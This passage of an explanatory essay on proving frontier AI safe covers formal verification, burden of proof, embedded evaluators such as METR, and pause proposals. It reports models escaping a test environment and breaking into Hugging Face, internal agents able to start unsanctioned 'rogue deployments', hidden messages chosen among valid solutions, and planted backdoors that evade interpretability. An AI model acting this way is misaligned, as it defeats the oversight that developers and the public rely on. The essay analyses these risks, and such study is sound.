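Extending this method from a tank to frontier AI rests on four premises: people can specify harm, they can model the world well enough, someone can find the proofs, and the resulting systems will be useful enough for companies to adopt. The best-known critique, Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is mostly about modeling, but the debate that followed covered all four.

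Programmers can specify many useful properties exactly, such as that nobody can log in without a valid password. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world. They also warn that a convenient proxy for harm may stop tracking actual harm once a powerful AI optimizes for the proxy.

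One programmer in the debate under Dickson's post showed that the problem arises even when only software is involved. Suppose that a program must not damage any other system, and that a database server has an undiscovered bug that a certain series of ordinary requests would trigger. To prove that the program will never send that series, someone would need a description of every system it could reach, including the bugs nobody has found. Proving that a program can't damage other systems is far harder than proving that outsiders can't break it.

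Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 framework, answered the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She would usually specify the states a system must avoid rather than try to define harm in general. Instead of showing that the AI's plan is safe, the verifier might only have to check that, after the AI's next step or two, a simple backup controller could still bring the system back to safety.

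Omohundro proposed restricting DNA synthesis machines to a list of permitted sequences. A biosafety board would decide which sequences are safe, and a proof would show that the machine won't make any others. The board could still make mistakes, but nobody would have to define harm mathematically.

These are good answers for machines with narrow tasks. Ammann concedes that the approach suits chatbots poorly because natural language is too open-ended.

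Developers can specify containment much better than they can specify good behavior, as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows. "No network traffic leaves the test environment" is an exact specification, and a barrier that provably met it could have kept OpenAI's models inside. But an agent that works on the open internet has to send traffic, and nobody knows how to write a formula that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

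### Modeling the world

Dickson's main objection is that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers of AI are in the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified the design of a computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even the possibility that a transistor in the computer would fail. By one estimate, programming errors account for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

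Biology is harder still. In 2022, researchers simulated an unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, which was about the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has some 36 trillion cells, so researchers cannot yet simulate a new virus's effects on a person over several years. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposals for DNA would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

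Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. The tank model, for example, puts an upper bound on how fast the temperature can change without predicting the temperature itself. She argues that scientists would not need to simulate a body to show that a virus cannot infect people. They could compare every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would err on the side of safety.

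This removes the need for a full simulation. But scientists would still have to know that their list of surface proteins was complete and that their calculations never missed a match. A virus that passed the check could still wipe out a wheat crop.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that good enough models of the world must be possible, because an AI is dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that requires a good model of the world.

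This inference is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the verifier's model has to be right about every plan the AI might propose. The AI may also have knowledge in its weights that the people writing the world model cannot read.

Omohundro relied on physics instead, arguing in the debate under Dickson's post that scientists already have complete laws for everyday matter and that engineers have built dependable design rules on them. Others objected that engineers mostly depend on measurements and large safety margins, and that nobody has derived how water freezes from the fundamental laws alone. Omohundro's better point was that people can design systems to be easy to verify. This is realistic for a chip or a lock, but the people who use an AI can't be redesigned that way.

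Part of the dispute was about what "guarantee" means. Dickson thought the advocates were promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the British government's research program in this field, replied that a specification can include probabilities. Dickson's reading fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote of a "guaranteed solution to the control problem", better than it fits the 2024 framework.

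Advocates also plan for the possibility that the world model is wrong. A monitor would compare what happens with what the model allows, and switch to the backup controller if the two disagree. One critic, who had attended the workshop where researchers drafted the framework, replied to Ammann that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. This is a fair objection to the word "guarantee", but it makes engineering sense to combine a proof with a monitor, because the proof protects against a bad controller only if the model is right, and the monitor can detect when the model is wrong. In the tank example, a monitor would detect the 4-degree reaction within a minute. That would help only if the plant had a stronger remedy than full cooling, such as a way to drain the tank.

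### Finding the proofs

Proving things about real software used to take a huge amount of work. Tegmark and Omohundro say it took "gargantuan effort" to write and verify seL4, the small core of an operating system. AI was already getting better at proofs when they wrote. In 2020, an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in one large collection, and two years later a Meta system reached 82.6%.

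On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he released the proof as about 17 million lines of code. The code was written for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and no paper accompanied it (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the result the next day.

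Length and difficulty are now weak reasons to think that nobody could find safety proofs. People don't need to read a 17-million-line proof if a small, trusted program can check it.

But people did have to check what the code proved. *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Lean organizations declared both the statement and the proof correct. They could judge the statement quickly because mathematicians have long agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis means. There is no agreed formula for "this model will not help cause a catastrophe", so an AI could write a flawless proof of the wrong one.

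Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, and argued that the hardest work comes earlier, in modeling and specification. AI can help there too, for example by finding cases that a draft specification gets wrong. But Ammann does not want to fully automate building the world model, because a misaligned AI could insert an error that served its own goals.

Better provers have not made frontier models themselves verifiable. Hatfield-Dodds says nobody can realistically verify the weights of a large language model. Ammann and Omohundro both agree, and their guarantees apply instead to the gatekeeper and the actions it lets through.

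### Whether anyone would use a proved system

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he argued in his talk that this cannot replace work on AI safety and that verified tools could not compete with generally capable AI.

A strict guarantee can make an AI much less useful, as Ammann's plan for preventing hidden messages shows. If a problem has several valid solutions, an AI could encode a secret message in which one it chooses. The verifier could therefore demand a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then convey at most one bit of information, by either giving the answer or declining to. But very few tasks have only one correct answer, and fewer still have one that anybody could prove is unique. Ammann would also accept a looser limit on how much information the choice can carry.

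She expects the approach to suit power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well, and thinks that many narrow systems together could provide broad coverage. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a specification can be reused for other AIs, so the cost per system should fall. These are good reasons for a grid operator to want a verified controller, but they give a company that sells a general-purpose assistant little reason to replace it.

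The largest practical trial of these ideas, Britain's £59 million Safeguarded AI program, has moved away from guaranteeing the behavior of powerful AI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began the program in 2024 under Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to show frontier AI working under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy, to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

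In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the program would stop paying for specialized AI models, because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later canceled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Its *Safeguarded AI* page says that the program had assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that this assumption turned out to be wrong. Ammann took over as director, and her revised plan of May 2026, also called *Safeguarded AI*, concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

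The program now concentrates on tools for writing proofs and on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from barriers that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, set a good precedent when seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. But the work of proving software correct has tended to grow steeply with the software's size, and the new projects have yet to show how far AI can change that.

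Security proofs of this kind would be useful evidence in a safety case because they would reduce the harm a misaligned or stolen model could do, but they would not show that the model is aligned.

### Opening the black box

Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a neural network, might offer another way to prove an AI system safe. If researchers could turn a network into readable code, they could verify the code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described doing this with a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool converted the network into a Python program, and his team then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those that were not in the training data.

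Addition is an ideal case because the algorithm is short and everyone agrees on the right answer. Tegmark and Omohundro call the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy verification. They also worry that only an AI with roughly human-level general intelligence could translate all its knowledge into code, in which case the method might arrive too late.

Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that the world model will often be easier to make readable than the AI itself, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They leave the question open because the answer may vary by field.

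Even without a proof, interpretability could provide strong evidence of safety. Suppose a tool flags 90% of models that are scheming and 5% of models that are not. A model that is not scheming is then 9.5 times as likely to pass as one that is (95% versus 10%). If a company initially put the probability of scheming at 3%, a pass would lower it to about 0.32%, close to the 0.25% limit that one researcher proposed for an AI company's total existential risk.

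It is hard to verify that the tool catches 90%. Researchers can train models to scheme and count how many the tool detects, but a model that developed hidden aims on its own might represent them differently. Someone could even use cryptography to plant a hidden behavior that is extremely hard to find without knowing what triggers it. Until researchers can better measure what their tools miss, a clean scan will be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

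## Who must prove safety and who checks

Tests, safety cases and mathematical proofs all leave some doubt about a frontier model's safety, so the outcome often depends on who bears the burden of proof. Whoever bears it loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

Suppose the evidence gives a 70% chance that a model is within its risk limit, and the standard of proof is 90%. If the developer must show that the model is safe, it cannot release the model, because 70% is below the standard. If the government must show that the model is dangerous, the release goes ahead, because the chance of danger is only 30%. With a 90% standard, the burden of proof decides every case in which the chance of safety is between 10% and 90%. Evidence of safety is weaker for AI than for bridges, so more AI cases fall in that range and the burden matters more.

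### Approval first or enforcement afterwards

A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts its evidence that the drug is safe and effective. Nobody can run a nuclear reactor without a license. Both are examples of prior approval, a system in which the developer must show safety before acting.

Under enforcement, a company may go ahead until the state shows that the company's work is too dangerous. American law on industrial chemicals worked this way for decades. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos and issued it in 1989. In 1991, a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. Scientists had known for decades that asbestos causes cancer, but the agency did not ban the last form still in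 use until 2024.

Some rules combine the two. Before a company first tests a drug on people, it sends the FDA its plans and animal data. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects, but the company cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

Rules for AI could also treat a regulator's failure to respond in time as either approval or refusal. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a plan that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported in May that CAISI had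 already completed more than 40 evaluations under voluntary agreements, some of them on unreleased models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative Safety* (Wasil, Clymer, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the burden of proof on the developers of high-risk AI. A company would have to make the case that its activities keep certain risks below a regulator's limits, even if nobody had found a problem.

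The company would need technical evidence about how the model behaves, what happens inside it and how training shaped it. It would also need evidence about its own security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. A company with a well-behaved model could still fail if its security were poor, because a thief could steal the model and strip out its safeguards. In the same year, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed a model law that would have required permits for advanced AI, as Mowshowitz describes in *RTFB*.

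Critics reply that no developer could meet this burden of proof, so the rule would amount to a ban. They are probably right that no leading company could meet a strict risk limit today.

Whether that amounts to a ban depends on what a company can do after failing. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, yet companies keep developing drugs because the FDA lets them gather evidence in stages. They give a new drug to a few dozen people, then to hundreds, then often to thousands, and the evidence they need grows with the number of people at risk. An AI regulator could let a company run a model in a sealed environment, then offer it to a few vetted customers, and later sell it widely.

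The comparison with drug trials has a limit because AI models, unlike drugs, can escape their tests, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of a test environment in July 2026. Containment would therefore have to meet a strict standard from the first stage, which is at least more manageable than proving good behavior. If no company could contain a model well enough to test it, the critics would be right, and legislators would have to choose between banning the work and letting the company proceed on a guess that its model is safe.

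### The proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic has also produced two proposals. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and in November Amodei outlined his own principles for legislation.

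| Proposal | Who must do or show what | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | The government evaluates models and can block dangerous ones, but there are no binding federal safety standards | House bill, revised by Representative Lori Trahan |
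| Anthropic's October draft | The government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked draft that Anthropic said it would partly rewrite |
| Amodei's November outline | The developer must assess risks and accept outside testing, and the government can block an unacceptable risk | Outline only |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to prior approval. But approval at release would not by itself cover internal deployment, so it would not have covered the unreleased prototype that helped break into Hugging Face.

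Anthropic's October draft instead put the burden of proof on the government, which would have had to show that the harm was both catastrophic and imminent. That would have been difficult for a model that might help someone build a weapon in two years' time. Even if the court required only that a catastrophe be more likely than not, a model with a 49% chance of causing one could still go ahead, which makes sense only if a catastrophe is no worse than a delay. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft also did not require evaluators to have a license.

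Amodei's outline is considerably stricter. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. After "a well-defined administrative process", the government could block training and internal deployment as well as commercial release. Amodei would make developers produce evidence, a duty that lawyers distinguish from the duty to persuade. His outline still falls some way short of affirmative safety, because his wording suggests that the government would have to conclude that the risk was unacceptable before it could stop a developer.

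The outline also differs from the October draft on state law. The draft would have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough". Amodei now wants to let states go further than Congress in most areas.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, with Trahan's support. The original bill combined limits on state law with transparency rules, independent audits, incident reports and an emergency power. Representative Scott Peters, a supporter, welcomed uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement that Obernolte's office published. The bill has since changed a good deal, and it now leaves stronger state laws in place. Without a binding federal standard, though, an auditor may be able to check only whether a company has kept its own promises, which could be weak.

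A June discussion draft by the same two sponsors would have required audits twice a year by state-licensed organizations, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. Audits that far apart could miss entire versions of a model, since GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra within about two months. Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can do the work of developing their successors, according to Rep. Whitesides's office, but it would not require anyone to prove safety.

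The proposals also differ on who pays when something goes wrong. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Amodei would keep existing law, which holds a company liable if it fails to take reasonable care, and would not let companies escape liability merely by complying with AI regulations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not sufficient. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and the victim usually has the burden of proof. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no court to hear the case and no company able to pay.

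### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone other than the developer has to check the evidence, whoever has the burden of proof. Until recently, outside assessors mostly tested models shortly before release. In 2026 they began working inside the companies as embedded evaluators, with roughly an employee's access.

METR ran a large trial of deeper access in February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also found that they lacked the means to make such a deployment hard to shut down. METR assessed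 the companies as a whole and planned to repeat the assessment at intervals, without waiting for product launches.

Evaluators also tested the companies' defenses from the inside. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. An employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

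In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of evaluators continuing access to check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. At the end of that month, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

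Avani Desai found a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who would audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. A promise to hire an independent auditor means little if the company can pick an undemanding one.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR's employee-like access had begun. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. In the same update, Anthropic said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

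### One check, step by step

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much an independent check depends on its terms. It appeared on November 5, after eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff.

An assessor first needs access. Anthropic gave METR internal benchmark scores, data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, forecasts for a future model, and about fifteen interviews with staff, but could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. An assessor working only from records and interviews can find contradictions between records but cannot easily find out what nobody recorded.

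The access still revealed something that outsiders could not have learned. In its public August report, Anthropic had described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the internal version, where it gave a central estimate slightly under two and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

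The scope of a check matters just as much. METR looked at research inside Anthropic, including models the public had never used, so it could date a new capability from the day most employees got access to it. A review at release would have come later and missed any model that Anthropic never released. But the company could narrow the scope. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

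Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR has its own funding and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But an assessor can depend on a company for more than money. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

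#### What the public could read

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

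The public evidence is much less conclusive than METR's headline suggests. It rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, hardly any speedup, to 2.9, almost a tripling. When METR included models from other developers, the figure was 1.4. Anyone who is confident that the pace of progress has about doubled must be trusting METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see.

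Anthropic said that the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race worse, which is a reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from a regulator or a second assessor bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

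If METR's estimate is right and the pace holds, this evidence will soon be out of date. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At twice the old rate, AI would progress about as much in that time as it used to in three years.

#### Who could stop the work

METR could publish its conclusions, but only Anthropic could decide what to do about them, including whether to stop the research.

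Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Unlike those supervisors, who have legal powers, METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic allows it. Legal powers are not enough by themselves, either. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had spotted problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

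### Friendly assessors and arbitrary regulators

An assessor's approval is useful only if the assessor would have refused to approve a dangerous system. Suppose an assessor passes 90% of safe systems and 15% of unsafe ones. A safe system is then six times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so a pass would raise an initial 80% confidence in safety to 96%. If the assessor becomes more lenient and passes 60% of unsafe systems, the published verdict would look the same, but it would raise confidence only from 80% to about 86%.

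In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

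METR's account of its spring trial supports part of this criticism. Companies could leave without an announcement, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and left after a bad result. METR set a "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its main findings. But METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence several times, which a captured assessor would be unlikely to do. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer.

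Evidence from another industry suggests that who selects and pays the auditor matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution.

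A regulator could use the same method for AI by licensing evaluators, assigning them and paying them out of a charge on all frontier developers. Far fewer people can assess a frontier model than can measure smoke, so the regulator would have few assessors to choose from at first. Each evaluator with deep access also gives thieves another possible way in. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information.

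Giving the government power to block models reduces the dependence on companies, but officials could abuse that power by holding up a company that had criticized them or approving a friendly company's model on weak evidence. In August 2026, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticized a White House framework for evaluating frontier models because the government would not publish its criteria, name the companies it covered or explain its decisions. Without that information, outsiders could not tell whether a decision was sound or a favor to a company.

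Amodei wants a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested judgments. He sees many huge problems with giving the government the power but would still do so, because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own risks against the public's interest.

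Clear procedures can make decisions less secretive, which would help against both dangers, though Lifland is right that they cannot make up for missing science. Cotra argues that when evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which are competent and which are too friendly. The same applies to a regulator that has to publish its criteria and explain its decisions.

A wrongful block is also easier to correct than a wrongful approval. A company can appeal a block, but approving a dangerous model may be irreversible. This favors giving the regulator the power to block, provided a block cannot last indefinitely without review.

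Courts can review such decisions without making the government prove that a catastrophe is imminent. In the Oyster Creek case, the judges asked whether the nuclear commission had followed its rules and had a reasonable basis for its decision. They did not decide for themselves whether the reactor was safe. A court could review an AI regulator's decisions in the same way, overturning a decision that had no evidence behind it while leaving the burden of proof on the developer. Judges can also examine trade secrets in private, so a company could contest a decision without showing the evidence to its competitors.

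## How a targeted slowdown differs from a general pause

If a government blocks one company's dangerous model, other companies may carry on. People who want to slow AI therefore mostly want to restrain all the leading developers at once. They call this a pause, a moratorium, a slowdown or "pacing", and often use the same word for very different plans.

A general pause would halt all AI research and development, whatever the system's size or purpose. A targeted slowdown restricts only work on the most capable models, leaving other AI research and existing products unaffected. It may slow progress on those models or, as proposed in the 2023 open letter, completely halt training at the frontier. Under either form of targeted slowdown, a hospital could keep using and even improving its image-recognition software.

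Five questions describe any restraint on AI:

1. What activity stops? It could be training the largest models, selling them, publishing research or making chips.
2. Whom does it bind? It could be one company, one country's companies or the whole world.
3. What triggers it? It could start at once, after an accident, or when a model fails a test.
4. What ends it? This is the resumption condition, such as a date passing or experts accepting evidence of safety.
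5. Who enforces it? Companies could police themselves, or governments could use fines, inspections or sanctions.

A targeted slowdown and a general pause differ in which activity they stop, but much of the public argument is about the other four questions. For example, two people may agree that frontier training should stop, but one may want American companies to halt it voluntarily for six months while the other wants a treaty that bans it everywhere for decades.

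### Alexander's five camps

In 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI among people who all thought AI was dangerous. They could not agree on what "pause" meant, and the blogger Scott Alexander sorted their views into five camps in *Pause For Thought* (2023).

- A *simple pause* starts now and lasts for a fixed time, such as six months. Many participants had signed the 2023 letter, but none would defend this version of its request.
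- A *surgical pause* starts just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts as long as the leader can afford. If the West were two years ahead of China, it could pause for slightly less than two years. The difficulty is knowing how close the danger is and how long the lead is.
- A *regulatory pause* lasts until governments have set up an agency that can examine new frontier models.
- A *total stop* has no planned end. Its supporters expect advanced models to fool regulators, or to be too dangerous even to test.
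- The *no pause* camp thinks a pause would do more harm than good.

The participants roughly agreed on what a successful pause would stop. Governments would ban frontier models, for example those trained with more computing power than GPT-4. Smaller models and new uses of existing ones would stay unrestricted or need approval from an agency, as drugs do. So the four kinds of restraint differ mainly in when they start, what ends them and who is in charge.

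A total stop might not stay targeted, though. Training methods and chips keep improving, so enforcers would have to restrict ever smaller computers to prevent anyone from building the same model. Alexander expected governments to give up before they reached people's laptops, but the stop might still delay the model by a few decades.

David Manheim, who argued for a regulatory pause, said afterwards that he was surprised by how misleading the terms were. He thought many opponents were against something the supporters had not proposed.

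### The main proposals compared

Four proposals made since the 2023 letter have either drawn the most attention or compete with it. The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, and Amodei set out his position that autumn. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, demands a worldwide treaty.

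| Proposal | What stops | Whom it binds | What triggers it | What ends it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | Starts at once | Unclear, but after at least six months | The companies, or governments if the companies fail to act |
| Superintelligence statement | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Starts at once | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Not specified |
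| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | An international effort, still to be set up |
| Amodei | Nothing stops, but frontier models improve more slowly | Companies in democracies, then China by agreement | Starts now | Developers proceed after taking "adequate time" for safety | The companies at first, then the law |
| PauseAI | Training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All members of the United Nations | Starts at once | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | An international agency |

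None of these proposals is a general pause. Even PauseAI exempts narrow systems, such as software that diagnoses cancer from images. By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) had also replaced GPT-4 in its headline demand with "the most powerful general AI systems", so the demand still targets frontier systems as they advance.

The details of PauseAI's 2024 proposal go further than its headline. It would require approval for training runs above a certain size, and suggests a threshold of one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, exceeded that with 1.5 billion. If dangerous models eventually became cheap to train, PauseAI would also consider limiting the publication of new algorithms and the improvement of consumer hardware.

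#### The superintelligence statement

The signatories of the 2025 statement want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that developers will do so "safely and controllably". The statement eventually had 71,390 signatures, according to its website. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reported that the signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and right.

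These resumption conditions are clearer than anything in the 2023 letter. They are also stricter in one way, because the public could refuse a superintelligence even if every scientist thought it was safe. But the signatories did not say who would measure scientific consensus or public support.

The activity they want to stop is much less clear. Companies train one model after another, each somewhat more capable than the last, and nobody knows in advance which one would be superintelligent. Banning only the training of that model might come too late, but banning every step towards it would stop most frontier training today.

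The policy writer Dean Ball and others objected that the statement had no details on how to carry out a moratorium. Alexander replied that a public consensus gives people a reason to work out the details.

#### The July 2026 statement

Nine months later Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed a statement that asked for those details. "Pacing the Frontier" asked Washington to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Ball wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be negligent.

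Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) gives the letter's full text and counts 1,224 signatures. A little under half came from Anthropic, where about 10% of the staff signed, compared with roughly 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

The signatories asked only for the means to slow down, so people with very different aims could sign. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complained that the wording played down the danger. If engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, officials would close it immediately.

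Soares is right that the text is mild, but that is also why so many senior people signed it. However, they may stop agreeing when the first real decision about whether to use the tools comes up.

In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI published a letter through the New York State Assembly (2026). They called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work, and to keep cooperating until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability.

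#### Stopping and approving

In his November essay, Amodei rejects a pause on AI development because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. These objections apply mostly to a long halt that China ignores and are much weaker against a short one that China joins. Amodei also wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he did not say what evidence would persuade it.

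Whether a restraint only stops work or also approves new work makes a large practical difference. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, calls stopping work "red-lighting" and approving it "green-lighting". To stop all training above some size, inspectors only have to find out whether anyone is doing it. To approve the next model, they also have to judge whether it is safe, which in an international agreement might mean showing rival countries the algorithms behind it.

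Governments could agree to stop first and decide how to approve new work later, but the stop might begin to fail before they have decided. Matthew Barnett raised the opposite worry in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He saw a considerable chance that a pause would turn into an indefinite ban, and pointed to temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the one on testing nuclear weapons above ground.

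### Promises to stop at a threshold

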